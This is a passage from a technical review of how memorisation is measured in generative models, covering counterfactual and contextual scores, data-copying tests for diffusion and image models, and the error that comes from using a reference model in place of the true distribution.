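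Van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, use the left-hand side of this equation as their score, in natural logarithms:

M(x) = log P(x | D) − log P(x | D without x)

Here P is the probability of x averaged over repeated training runs, since two runs on the same data give different models. Retraining once per example would take too much computation, so they divided the data into ten parts, trained a model on each combination of nine, and repeated this with ten different divisions. Each example was therefore in the training data for 90 of the 100 models and absent for the other 10.

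In their experiments, one image of a handwritten digit had a log probability of about −178 under models that had not trained on it and −97 under models that had. The difference is 81 nats, or about 117 bits. But −97 was roughly the average for images of the same digit, so the final probability looked ordinary. The effect of training on the image was visible only by comparison with the models that had not trained on it.

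For language models, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted a definition that Vitaly Feldman had proposed for classifiers:

mem(x) = E_{S∋x} [M(A(S), x)] − E_{S∌x} [M(A(S), x)]

S is a random subset of the data, A(S) is the model trained on it, and M measures how well that model does on x. The first average covers subsets that contain x, and the second covers those that don't. For each of three datasets, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of roughly two million documents. About 100 models had therefore trained on any given document and about 300 had not, so they used the same 400 models to score every document in a dataset.

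M was the share of tokens for which the model's top guess was right. A press release in capital letters scored 0.65, meaning that training on it raised accuracy by 65 percentage points. A news report about a suspended student scored 0.28. Two nearly identical articles about stock options, one on Abercrombie & Fitch and one on a property company, each scored about 0.04, because the models could learn the template from the many similar articles. The hardest documents also scored low, because the models couldn't learn them well even when trained on them.

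Accuracy is a coarser measure than code length. If training raises a token's probability from one in a million to 20%, its code length falls by 17.6 bits, but the model's accuracy doesn't change if another token has 30%. Some documents that scored low may therefore have left a good deal of information in the models.

### The cost of leaving things out

Zhang and colleagues could use the same models for many documents because they left three quarters of the data out of each training run. A researcher who accepts more noise can use fewer models. *TRAP* (2026) trains two models with the same recipe on complementary halves of a dataset and compares the probabilities they give to an example from one of the halves. The difference, averaged over random splits and training runs, equals the counterfactual effect of including the example when each model sees half the data. A single pair of models therefore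 gives an unbiased estimate, though it can be far off for any one example.

Removing only the example being tested is closer to the original question but takes much more compute. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, did this for 50 passages from Wikipedia, each ending in a named entity. They trained 50 separate GPT-2 models for each random seed, plus one on the full data.

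They propose a substitute that needs no retraining. It divides the probability of a passage's ending after its own opening by the average probability of that ending after other openings from the training data. "John Doe" is a likely ending for many sentences about a murder, so a high probability after one of them is weak evidence of memorisation. Across the 50 passages, the logarithm of this ratio correlated with the counterfactual score at 0.71. In the largest OPT and Llama models they tested, 55% to 90% of the sequences that would count as memorised under a verbatim test did not meet the new criterion.

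But the substitute doesn't account for a rule that links an ending to its opening. In the 1,024-string language with 64 training strings, the ideal generaliser assigns a probability of 1 to a training string's ending after its own opening and 0 after the other 63 openings. The ratio is 64, the same as for the ideal memoriser. For the same reason, a model that can count would get a high ratio on a training line of consecutive numbers.

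### The best loss without the string

A left-out baseline also changes during training. At first, a model gets better at predicting a string it has never seen, because it is learning the language. Later it often gets worse, as it memorises other strings. Ghosh and colleagues argue that the fair comparison is with the best the model ever did on the string without training on it. They call the result *contextual memorisation*. If loss_in(s, e) is the loss on string s at epoch e when s is in the training data, and loss_out(s, e) is the loss when it isn't, then

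contextual(s, e) = [min loss_out(s) − loss_in(s, e)] / min loss_out(s)

where the minimum is over all epochs. The score is zero until the training loss falls below that minimum. Their version of counterfactual memorisation uses the left-out loss at the same epoch instead:

counterfactual(s, e) = [loss_out(s, e) − loss_in(s, e)] / loss_out(s, e)

The table tracks an invented string with a true code length of 60 bits. The last two columns give the numerators of the two scores, in bits.

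| Epoch | Bits, in training | Bits, left out | Excess bits | Counterfactual gap | Contextual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 | −30 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 78 | 80 | −18 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 70 | 75 | −10 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 64 | 72 | −4 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 60 | 74 | 0 | 14 | 12 |
| 6 | 55 | 78 | 5 | 23 | 17 |

Counterfactual memorisation begins at epoch 2 and contextual memorisation at epoch 3, but excess bits are positive only from epoch 6. By then the counterfactual gap is 23 bits. The contextual gap excludes 6 of these, which come from the left-out model getting worse since epoch 4.

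Ghosh and colleagues prove that the contextual measure is always stricter than the counterfactual one. The lowest left-out loss is never higher than the left-out loss at the current epoch, so a training loss below the lowest value is also below the current one. Contextual memorisation therefore never begins before counterfactual memorisation. Each score is 1 minus the ratio of training loss to baseline, so a lower baseline gives a lower score. At epoch 6 in the table, the contextual score is 17/72, or 24%, and the counterfactual score is 23/78, or 29%.

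### Which strings come first

Ghosh and colleagues tested these measures on strings from probabilistic grammars. In total, they used ten artificial languages and 18 open models with between 0.5 billion and 13 billion parameters. In the main set-up, they fine-tuned pretrained models for 50 epochs on 16 to 1,024 strings.

In one experiment, researchers trained Mistral-7B with and without each of three strings from a low-entropy language: one common, one less common and one rare. To leave a string out, they removed every copy of it. Under a fixed threshold, which counts a string as memorised when its loss falls below 0.2, the model memorised the common string at epoch 6, the less common one at epoch 10 and the rare one at epoch 12. The counterfactual and contextual measures gave the opposite order.

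The order reverses because a common string uses the grammar's common expansions, which also appear in many other strings. A model can learn to predict it fairly well without training on it, so its left-out loss is low and its training loss takes longer to fall below that level. A rare string has a higher left-out loss, so its training loss falls below that level sooner.

The reversal comes from three strings and one model. It was only partial in a second language, where two of the strings began to count as counterfactually memorised at the same epoch. The more general result is that the measures disagree about when memorisation starts. Ghosh and colleagues found this in natural text too, including English, German, Chinese, Swahili and Bengali.

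In their larger experiments, they used held-out strings instead of retraining. Strings that occur equally often in the language tend to have similar losses, so the lowest loss of a held-out string can approximate the lowest left-out loss of a training string with the same frequency. They checked this against retraining with three models, three languages and four training set sizes. The approximation was close and improved as the training set grew. They acknowledge that two strings can be equally frequent but differ in difficulty.

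LeBrun and colleagues' 50 groups allow a similar comparison. Within each group, the difference between the average error on training sentences and on held-out sentences estimates how much the model gained from training on the former. The group's true probability cancels out of this difference, but the researchers needed it to form groups of comparable sentences.

### Memorisation at the best epoch

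Ghosh and colleagues also found that the models in their experiments had memorised some training strings by the time they reached their lowest average loss on held-out strings. At that epoch, both left-out measures classed nearly all the training strings of a high-entropy language as memorised, along with a sizeable share of those from a low-entropy one. The fixed threshold of 0.2 classed none of the high-entropy strings as memorised and nearly all of the low-entropy ones. A threshold that suits one language can be useless for another, because a model may easily reach a given loss by learning the rules of one language but be unable to reach it that way in the other.

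The researchers conclude that some memorisation is unavoidable when a model learns a language as well as it can, but their evidence supports a narrower claim. They count any string with a score above zero. Because the baseline comes from comparable held-out strings when their loss is lowest, the result mostly shows that training loss was already below held-out loss at that point. This is unsurprising for models trained repeatedly on at most 1,024 strings. Theorems by Brown and colleagues show that memorisation can be necessary, but only for tasks constructed for the purpose.

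With larger training sets, the models learned the language better and more strings passed the fixed threshold, but counterfactual and contextual memorisation both fell. Learning the language better lowers the loss on a string left out of training, so less of the string's low loss after training on it can be attributed to memorisation.

Ghosh and colleagues used these results to design a training method. After each epoch, *memorisation-aware training* checks what share of held-out strings the model predicts less well than before. It then drops the same share of training strings, starting with those that have the lowest loss, and brings a string back if its loss rises again. In the artificial languages, this reduced contextual memorisation and made the loss more even across held-out strings, while the average loss was similar or lower. When they pretrained a model from scratch on natural text,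 the loss was again more even, but the average was slightly higher on most of the datasets. Held-out strings that guide training are normally no longer a fair test, so the researchers repeated the experiment with a separate validation set, and memorisation was still comparable or lower.

### Departure from the truth or dependence on one example

Ghosh and colleagues imagine an English speaker and a German speaker who both learn a German paragraph by heart. The German speaker could have guessed many of the words anyway, so the English speaker has to memorise more. A left-out baseline captures this difference, but excess bits miss it. The paragraph has the same true probability whoever recites it, so two perfect recitals have the same excess.

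Both answers are valid because they measure different things. Excess bits measure how far a model's probabilities go beyond what the process justifies, while a left-out baseline measures how much the model's knowledge of an example depends on having trained on it. Someone who wants to know whether a person's data affected a model needs the left-out comparison, even if the model has learned the language badly. Ghosh and colleagues associate the counterfactual measure with privacy because any difference between the two losses could reveal that a string was in the training data. They intend the contextual measure for studying learning, and they decline to say which measure is better.

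In an artificial language, a researcher can use the true probability and the left-out loss together. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a string produced by 23 choices between two equally likely expansions, so its true code length is 23 bits. Suppose a model that never trained on this string needs at best 26 bits to encode it, and a model that did train on it needs 22. The contextual gap is 4 bits. Of these, 3 bits make up for what the first model failed to learn about the grammar, and the grammar can't explain the remaining 1. The left-out loss alone wouldn't show whether a model could do better than 26 bits without training on the string.

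Computing excess bits also takes only one trained model when the process is known, and the chance that an unrelated string reaches K excess bits is then at most 2^−K. The proof of this bound relies on dividing by p while averaging over draws from p, so the bound doesn't hold for a left-out baseline, which replaces p in the ratio with another trained model. Researchers who use a left-out baseline therefore have to train more models to measure how much the score varies by chance.

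Duplicates also cause problems for left-out baselines. Suppose a training set of 64 strings from the small language contains one string twice, and a model stores the whole set, giving each string a probability proportional to its count. The repeated string has a probability of 2/64, which is a code length of 5 bits and an excess of 5 bits. If the researcher removes one copy and retrains, the probability is 1/63 and the code length is 5.98 bits. The leave-one-out score is only about 1 bit, even though the original model has stored the string. Removing both copies would make the score infinite, because the retrained model would give the string zero probability.

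Zhang and colleagues' low scores for the stock-option articles have the same cause, but in that case it isn't obvious what else to remove. Deleting exact copies leaves the near-copies, and deleting those leaves other articles built on the same template. If the researcher then deletes every article about stock options, the score will mostly measure what the model learned about the subject in general. A known process avoids this choice because p(x) already specifies how much of the wording a model could predict from the process alone.

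## How is memorisation measured for images and other continuous data?

Excess bits compare the probability that a model gives a string with the probability that the true process gives it. For continuous data, such as points in a plane or the brightness of pixels, both probabilities are zero for any exact value. If the true process picks a number evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of getting exactly 0.5 is zero, and so is the chance of repeating any training example exactly. An exact repeat from a model would therefore be conclusive evidence of memorisation, but a model that memorised its training data would never produce one if it added a little noise to every copy.

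The ratio of densities, q(x)/p(x), still makes sense because the units cancel. But it is infinite for a model that stores a point exactly, and many image generators can't compute the density of their own outputs. Researchers therefore compare the probability that the model and the true process assign to a small region around a training example. In the example above, numbers between 0.49 and 0.51 have a true probability of 2%. A model that produces them 10% of the time gives the region five times its true probability, an excess of 2.3 bits.

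### Too much probability near a training point

Bhattacharjee, Dasgupta and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Data-Copying in Generative Models*, turned this comparison into a definition. An output x′ is a copy of the training example x if some ball B, centred on x and containing x′, meets two conditions:

q(B) ≥ λ p(B) and p(B) ≤ γ

Here q(B) and p(B) are the probabilities that the model and the true process give to the ball. The researcher chooses λ, which is greater than 1 and sets how much the model must over-produce outputs in the ball. The constant γ keeps the ball small, so that only outputs close to x can count as copies. The *data-copy rate* is the share of the model's outputs that are copies of some training example.

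A model that outputs training examples at random has a data-copy rate of 1. As the ball B around one of the n examples shrinks, its true probability p(B) falls towards zero, while its probability under the model, q(B), stays at 1/n or more. A perfect model has a rate of 0 because q(B) equals p(B) for every ball and λ is greater than 1.

The third case uses "half-moons", a standard data set of points scattered around two interlocking crescents. The model copies training points 40% of the time and otherwise produces blurred versions of the true data. Its data-copy rate is 40% by construction, provided the copies are close enough for the chosen γ. Bhattacharjee and colleagues moved each copy by a random distance of up to 0.02 and set γ to 0.00025. A disc of radius 0.02 usually has a true probability larger than γ, and by a rough calculation the definition would count only about half the copies.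 The rate therefore depends heavily on the two constants, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge.

The definition also misses copies that the model has transformed. If an image generator stored its training photographs and applied a colour filter to each, the results would be far from the originals in pixel values and the rate could be zero. A high rate doesn't prove that the training data caused the concentration. If the true data form two equal clusters and a model learns one perfectly and the other not at all, it gives every small ball in the learned cluster twice its true probability. With λ = 2, outputs near training points would count as copies even though the model had stored no training points. Excess bits had the same problem with the model that produced only strings beginning with 0.

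When the true process is known, a researcher can compute the probability p(B) of a ball B or estimate it by drawing as many fresh examples as necessary. Otherwise, the researcher has to estimate it from the training set, and a ball with a probability of 0.00025 would contain an average of only 0.5 points from a sample of 2,000. Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead estimate the probability of a larger ball and scale it down. In two dimensions, for example, a disc with a tenth of the radius should have about a hundredth of the probability. This works only if the true density is smooth at small scales. They prove that, without a limit on how rough the true distribution can be, no method can guarantee an accurate copy rate from any fixed amount of data, because a process that naturally produces tight clumps can look just like a model that copies.

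Measuring each point separately also matters because copying can be confined to part of the data. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) predicts that, as the training set grows, copying disappears first where examples are dense and last where they are sparse. One model can then produce both copies and new images, and an average over all its outputs would hide the difference.

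### Distances to the nearest training example

An older test, which Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020) proposed in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, needs only three samples: the training set, some held-out examples and some outputs from the model. It measures how far each output and each held-out example is from the nearest training example. If the model has learned p exactly, an output should be farther away than a held-out example in about half of all pairs. With m outputs, n held-out examples and U pairs in which the output is farther, the score is

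Z_U = (U − mn/2) / √(mn(m + n + 1)/12)

A strongly negative score on Meehan and colleagues' measure means that outputs are unusually close to the training data, which they interpret as copying. A strongly positive score indicates underfitting. Meehan and colleagues showed that their score fell sharply as a simple model copied its training data more closely, while several popular measures of image quality and variety hardly changed.

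One weakness of this test is that underfitting can hide copying. If some outputs are almost on top of training points and others are much too far away, the ranks can average out. To address this, Meehan and colleagues divided the data into clusters, tested each one and averaged the scores. This helps only if the copying is concentrated in whole clusters. On the half-moons data, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the test without clusters missed copying even at a rate of 40%. With 20 clusters, it detected copying at rates of 30% and 40% but not at 10% or 20%. Their own method detected copying at all four rates and found none in a perfect model. They designed the example to be hard for the older test, so it doesn't show how often the problem arises in practice.

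The test can also wrongly indicate memorisation in a model that has never seen the training data. Majhi and Bagchi drew 200 training points and 200 held-out points from a 10-dimensional bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Their model was another bell curve with the same centre and a standard deviation of s = 0.7. It had no access to the training points, but its 500 outputs scored −9.8. When each output was paired with each held-out point, the output was farther from the training set in only about 26% of pairs.

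The score is low because the model's outputs crowd into the middle, where they are closer to every real point, whether or not it was in the training set. With s = 1.3, the outputs were too spread out and the score was +10.3. A model that copied a fifth of its outputs scored only −3.7, so the model with crowded outputs scored much lower than the one that copied, even though it had copied nothing. The test's calculation is valid, but a low score shows only that the model differs from the true process in a way that brings its outputs closer to the training set.

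### Swapping the labels

Majhi and Bagchi propose a *swap test* to separate the two explanations. It requires equal numbers of training and held-out examples, and it works as follows:

1. Choose a statistic that measures how much more closely the outputs resemble the training examples than the held-out ones. A simple choice is the share of outputs whose nearest real example is in the training set.
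2. Pool the real examples, shuffle the "training" and "held-out" labels at random, and compute the statistic again.
3. Repeat this B times and count the shuffles that score at least as high as the true labels.

The p-value is (1 + that count)/(1 + B). If the model's outputs don't depend on which examples were in training, the true labels are one more random labelling, and the chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less is at most 5%. This holds for any statistic and any sample size, as long as the held-out examples come from the same source as the training examples. When the process that generates the data is known, a researcher can ensure this by drawing both sets from it. Some conformal tests for text rely on a similar argument.

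For the model with s = 0.7, the p-value was 0.91, so the swap test found no evidence of copying. For the model that copied a fifth of its outputs, the p-value was 0.0005, the lowest possible with 1,999 shuffles.

Majhi and Bagchi also trained small diffusion models on subsets of CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour photographs, and sampled 500 images from each model. They counted an output as a copy if its distance from a training image was at most a quarter of the typical distance between neighbouring real images. The swap test used 199 shuffles, so the lowest possible p-value was 0.005.

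| Training images | Copies among 500 outputs | Different images copied | Swap-test p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 483 | 96 | 0.005 |
| 200 | 401 | 128 | 0.005 |
| 500 | 103 | 74 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 0.13 |
| 1,000, trained three times as long | 24 | 21 | 0.055 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 50,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.66 |

Copying had almost disappeared once the training set reached 1,000 images, but some returned with longer training. This fits Bonnaire and colleagues' finding that larger training sets delay memorisation. The results for the two largest training sets are less conclusive, because the comparison covered only 2,000 of each model's training images and would have missed copies of the others.

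The p-values in the table come from a statistic that considers only very small distances, which affects what a positive result means. The researchers had 24 models, including diffusion models and other kinds of generator, that copied essentially nothing. The share of outputs nearest to a training image gave a positive result for seven of them, while a count of near-duplicates gave none. Those seven positives may still be correct, because an overfitted model's outputs can lean slightly towards its training images without any being a copy, and the swap test correctly detects this dependence on the training set. The near-duplicate count was also better at finding rare copies. It detected 10 copies among 500 outputs every time, whereas the nearest-image share needed about 50.

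### Predicting when a diffusion model will memorise

Knowing the true process can also help predict when memorisation will begin. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2025) uses a mixture of K equally likely bell curves in d dimensions, all with variance σ², as the true process. The best possible *denoiser*, which estimates a clean example from a noisy one, has an exact formula for such a mixture. The paper's model uses the same formula, but training sets the centres of its M bell curves and their shared variance. The model can match the true process exactly when M = K. If M equals the number of training examples, N, it can also put one curve on each example, shrink the variance to zero and reproduce the training set.

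Their hypothesis was that training favours whichever of two strategies has the lower training loss. One strategy is to use the true process. The other is to store M of the N training examples and ignore the rest. The best possible loss on the training set belongs to a denoiser that has stored all N examples, so the researchers measured how far each strategy falls short of it:

- shortfall of the true process ≈ dσ² / (ψσ² + 1)
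- shortfall of storing M examples ≈ C (1 − M/N) dσ²

Here ψ is the ratio of signal to noise, and C is a constant between 1 and 2. The true process has a small shortfall on every example because the noise hides the exact position of the clean example. The storing strategy has almost no shortfall on the examples it has stored, but on the others it outputs a stored example from the same cluster, which produces a large error.

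As M grows, fewer examples remain unstored, and storing eventually becomes the better strategy. Setting the two shortfalls equal gives the crossing point:

M* ≈ N × (1 − r/C)

where r is a weighted average of 1/(ψσ² + 1) over the noise levels used in training. For example, with σ² = 1 and a single noise level at which ψ = 6.7, r is 0.13, so storing wins once M exceeds 87% to 94% of N, depending on C. The main prediction is that the onset of memorisation is proportional to the number of training examples.

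To check it, Buchanan and colleagues trained 20 models of different sizes in each of 64 settings, with 50 to 200 training examples, 30 to 60 dimensions and 3 to 12 clusters. They called an output memorised if its distance to the nearest training example was at most a third of its distance to the second nearest. Half the outputs were memorised when M was close to 0.8N, whatever the number of dimensions or clusters. A second experiment, with randomly coloured pictures of clothing, showed a similar transition.

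This supports the claim that the onset is proportional to N, but the theory didn't predict the figure of 0.8. That figure depends on how much weight each noise level gets. The researchers chose the weights that best matched the observed onsets, then tested them on settings they had kept aside. They also started training with the bell curves centred on training examples and with almost no variance, because random starting points trained badly. This might have favoured memorisation, although the smaller models still moved away from it and learned something close to the true process.

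The storing strategy also shows why the gap between training and held-out loss is an unreliable sign of copying. A model that stores only a few of its training examples has a high loss on nearly all the others and an equally high loss on held-out examples. The gap is therefore small, even though every output is a copy.

Some outputs are neither copies nor good samples. In an experiment from *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, the true process produces points on a circle. A diffusion model trained on two points reproduced them, and one trained on 1,000 points learned the whole circle. With nine training points, the outputs also clustered at a few places where there was no training point. The thesis calls these outputs "spurious" and identifies them in image models as outputs that are far from every training image but very close to other outputs of the same model. Bhattacharjee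 and colleagues' definition would not count them as copies, because it applies only to regions around training examples.

### Training the same model on different samples

The true density of photographs is unknown, but a researcher can still test whether a model depends on its particular training examples. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues trained pairs of denoisers on non-overlapping sets of celebrity photographs, then generated an image from each denoiser, starting from the same random noise.

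With up to 100 training images, each denoiser produced near-copies of images in its own training set, so the two outputs differed. With 1,000, the outputs resembled training images but had distortions. With 100,000, the two denoisers produced almost the same face, and it didn't look like any image in either training set. If two models with no training images in common produce the same output, that output can't depend much on any particular training image.

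Kadkhodaie and colleagues define generalisation as this lack of dependence on the sample, and they point out that the definition doesn't require the model to be right. In the 1,024-string language, for example, two models that produced only strings beginning with 0 could agree perfectly while both missing half the language.

Measuring such errors requires images for which the best possible denoiser is known. On artificial images made of smooth regions with smooth edges, the network's error fell almost as fast as theoretically possible as the noise decreased. The network did less well on pictures of a single disc, which vary in only five ways: the disc's size, its two coordinates, and the brightness of the disc and the background. At low noise, an ideal denoiser would remove everything that didn't correspond to a change in one of these five, but the network also kept some rippling patterns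 along the edge and in the background. Checking whether two networks agree could not have revealed this error, because both would probably make it.

### Agreement without the main factor

Maillard and Goldt (2026), in *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models*, calculated how far agreement can run ahead of learning. Their true process is a bell curve in d dimensions with a variance of 1 in every direction except one, where the variance is 1 + β. This direction represents the main hidden factor in the data, such as the lighting in a set of photographs. The model estimates the variances and correlations from n examples and uses them to turn random noise into new examples. For very large d, the researchers could calculate three quantities exactly:

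- m, the similarity between an output and the closest training example
- q, the similarity between the outputs of two separately trained models given the same noise (not to be confused with the model's distribution q)
- Q, how closely the two models agree on the direction with the greatest variance.

Memorisation, m, fades after relatively few examples. Agreement, q, rises gradually once n is comparable to d, and it doesn't depend on β. Q stays at zero until n/d reaches 1/β², when the models begin to find the main factor. If β is 0.5, this takes four examples per dimension. By then, according to the formula for a model without regularisation, the models' outputs have a similarity of about 0.94 out of 1. With a stronger factor, the models can find it before their outputs agree.

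Agreement can be high without the main factor because q averages over all d directions, so a single direction hardly affects it. The KL divergence has the same limitation. A model that gives the special direction a variance of 1 instead of 1.5 needs only about 0.07 extra bits per example, however many dimensions there are. Maillard and Goldt show that q bounds the KL divergence per dimension from above and below, while Q is related to a distance based on the single direction in which the two distributions differ most. Which measure matters depends on the purpose. A scientist using a generative model to discover what drives the data would care about the main factor, even though missing it barely affects the average code length.

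In photographs, a few broad patterns of light and dark account for much of the variation, so the leading directions of two models match very early and Q is uninformative. After correcting for these patterns, Maillard and Goldt found a sharp transition in diffusion models trained on faces, including in the images that Kadkhodaie and colleagues had generated. But nobody knows the true factors behind these photographs, so the corrected measure still only compares what two models learned.

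### Drifting apart while still improving

Kadkhodaie and colleagues compared finished models. In *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison throughout training, using 15 models trained on separate sets of 1,024 small greyscale photographs of faces. The models' outputs at first became more alike, then became less alike even though the loss on held-out images kept falling for some time. When this loss was lowest, the outputs of different models were visibly different and some resembled training images, but fewer than one in a thousand outputs met the usual criterion for a copy.

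With photographs, the researchers couldn't directly check whether the models were still getting closer to the truth as they diverged. They therefore repeated the experiment with a probabilistic grammar that produces strings of 16 symbols. They represented the symbols as numbers so that they could add noise, and computed exactly what a perfect denoiser would output. Again, models trained on different samples began to diverge while each was still approaching the perfect denoiser.

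Garnier-Brun and colleagues explain this by the order in which models learn. Every sample contains enough evidence of the broad structure, so all the models learn it in the same way. The finer details are harder to estimate, and what a model learns about them depends more on its particular training examples. The model can still improve on average, because a partly correct estimate of the details is better than none. In these experiments, the models were already becoming biased towards their own training data well before held-out loss reached its minimum, the point at which training is commonly stopped as a precaution against memorisation.

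## What goes wrong when a reference model replaces the true distribution?

*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) describes the true distribution of natural text as "unknown and complex". Researchers therefore usually replace p(x), the true probability of a string x, with r(x), the probability that a reference model gives it. The score then depends on what the reference model has learned as well as on what the tested model has stored.

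### Does text have a single true distribution?

*Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI* (2026) argues that every sentence has a true probability, which a machine could in principle compute from an "ideal corpus" containing the whole population of text. But that probability depends on which texts someone decides to include in the population. The word "COVID-19" has almost no probability in English from 2018 and a much higher one in English from 2021. The mix of sources also affects these probabilities. If poems make up 1% of one corpus and 0.1% of an otherwise similar one, the code length of a typical poem is about log2 10 ≈ 3.3 bits longer under the second.

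Some evidence suggests that text behaves like a mixture of many processes. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) used four open models to measure how many bits the next character needs as the amount of preceding text increases. For web text, the number was still falling slowly after about 10,000 characters. Poetry needed more bits per character and seemed to level off, though this may partly reflect what the models had trained on. Scheibner and colleagues take the continuing fall as evidence that distant parts of a text depend directly on each other. They also consider a hidden variable shared by the whole text, which a reader can identify more precisely as they read on. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) similarly models the slow fall as uncertainty about which "effective grammar" a text follows. A mixture of grammars is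 still a single distribution, but whoever assembles the corpus decides how much weight each grammar gets.

Researchers also have to decide whether copying is part of the process that generates text. The creators of FineWeb, a large collection of web text, had already removed repeated documents, but when Morris and colleagues shortened its sequences to 64 tokens, 1–2% of them became duplicates. There would be far fewer repeats of that length if writers wrote every passage from scratch.

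Suppose a famous quotation would have a code length of 100 bits if all writers used only their own words. But writers also quote, and one passage in a million is this quotation, so its code length under the process that includes quoting is 20 bits. A model that gives the quotation a probability of one in a million has 80 excess bits under the first process and none under the second. Facts also raise the question of which process to use as the reference. Thousands of documents name the capital of France and perhaps only one contains a particular phone number, but many facts fall between these extremes.

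In the extreme case, the corpus itself could be used as the true distribution. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) points out that a long enough prefix occurs only once in a corpus, so the next token would have zero entropy. Even the ideal memoriser would then have no excess bits.

Natural text has no single true distribution, because the distribution depends on what counts as general knowledge. A researcher who picks a reference model decides what counts, often without saying so.

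### The reference's own error

The score against a reference splits into two parts:

log2 [q(x)/r(x)] = log2 [q(x)/p(x)] + log2 [p(x)/r(x)]

Memorisation measured against a reference model has two parts, the excess bits and the *reference error*. The reference error is how many more bits the string takes to encode under the reference than under the true process. Averaged over fresh text, it equals the KL divergence D(p‖r), which is never negative, so a weak reference makes memorisation look larger than it is.

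If a reference model needs 0.05 bits per token more than the true distribution p, it adds an average of 64 × 0.05 = 3.2 bits to the score of a 64-token string. A model that had learned p perfectly and stored nothing would then appear to have memorised an average of 3.2 bits per string, even for strings it had never seen. Over a million training strings, this comes to 3.2 million bits, about as much as a model with 900,000 parameters can store at 3.5 bits per parameter.

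A reference model that trained on the tested string can have the opposite effect. It may assign the string a probability above its true one, which makes the reference error negative and hides some or all of the memorisation. The table shows both effects for a training string in the 1,024-string language.

| Reference | Bits under the reference | Score of the equal mixture | Score of the ideal generaliser |
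|---|---|---|---|
| True process | 10 | 3.09 | 0 |
| Twenty independent coin flips | 20 | 13.09 | 10 |
| Ideal memoriser of the same 64 strings | 6 | −0.91 | −4 |
| Equal mixture trained on the same 64 strings | 6.91 | 0 | −3.09 |
| Equal mixture trained on 64 other strings | 11 | 4.09 | 1 |

In the bottom row, the equal mixture scores 4.09 bits, the same as a left-out baseline, because the reference shares the tested model's weaknesses but was not trained on the string.

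If researchers knew the entropy of text, they could subtract it from the reference's average loss to get the reference's average error. But they can only estimate the entropy by extrapolating from the losses of larger and larger models. A 2022 study of the language model Chinchilla estimated it at 1.69 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) fitted the same formula to data recovered from one of that study's graphs and got 1.82. The difference is about 11 bits over 64 tokens. The newer figure is probably better, because the original fitting procedure stopped too early, but its standard error alone is nearly 3 bits over 64 tokens.

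The choice of formula matters as well. *Scaling Laws for Code* compares a formula with a limit well above zero to one with a limit close to zero. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) allows the entropy of web text from August 2026 to lie between 0.260 and 0.334 nats per byte. At four or five bytes per token, that range is about 30 bits wide for a 64-token string, roughly ten times the error in the example above.

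Ravanbakhsh and colleagues explain that comparing several reference models reveals only the errors they don't share. If all the models are too small to learn some pattern in the text, they can agree closely and still be wrong.

### FineWeb against two references

Morris and colleagues used reference models to extend their capacity experiments to natural text. They trained models of different sizes on 64-token sequences from FineWeb, after removing the remaining duplicates. One reference model had the same number of parameters as the tested model but had trained on the entire dataset. The other, which they called the oracle, was the model with the lowest loss on the evaluation data, and it could be much larger than the tested model.

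Memorisation per sequence rose with model size and fell as the training set grew. Measured against the oracle, memorisation first rose with training set size and then fell. Morris and colleagues interpret the fall as a shift from memorising to generalising once the model's capacity is full. They also note that by this stage the model predicts text less well, on average, than the oracle.

That last point alone could produce the fall. Their estimate sets negative scores to zero, so it leaves out what a model has stored about a string if the oracle still predicts that string better.

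The same-size reference has a different problem when the tested model also trains on the entire dataset. The two models then have the same size and training data, so the tested model's average score should be close to zero however much it has stored. When the tested model trains on a smaller dataset, both references have still trained on the tested strings, because their training data includes that dataset. This probably hides little memorisation of an average string, since a model trained on a very large dataset can't retain much about each one, but it could matter for unusual strings.

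Morris and colleagues' explanation may still be right. The rate at which their models completed training strings also fell towards the rate for unseen strings, and that comparison doesn't use a reference model. But how far measured memorisation falls, and where the fall begins, depend on the reference model.

The choice of reference model also affects which strings seem most memorised. In a model with 20 million parameters, trained on more text than it could store, the sequences with the rarest words tended to have the highest scores. Seventeen of the top twenty contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, although the corpus was mostly English. A reference model trained mainly on English is likely to predict these languages badly, which would inflate their scores. At least one high score reflected real memorisation, because the model could reproduce a whole Japanese sequence from its first token.

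With a stronger reference, more abilities also count as general knowledge. A reference that can't do arithmetic assigns about 100 bits to the 31 digits of 2^100, nearly as many as to random digits, while one that can assigns almost none. A tested model that has stored the answer and one that has calculated it would both score about 100 bits against the weak reference and about zero against the strong one, so neither reference distinguishes the two models.

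### Guessing what was in the training set

Morris and colleagues also tested *membership inference*, which means guessing whether a string was in a model's training data. Their method guesses "yes" if the model's loss on the string is below a cut-off. They measured success by the F1 score, which combines the share of training strings found with the share of "yes" guesses that are right. In their experiments, a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. They fitted a formula to the results on text:

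F1 = ½ × [1 + 1.34 × σ(−0.034 × (D/C − 33.14))]

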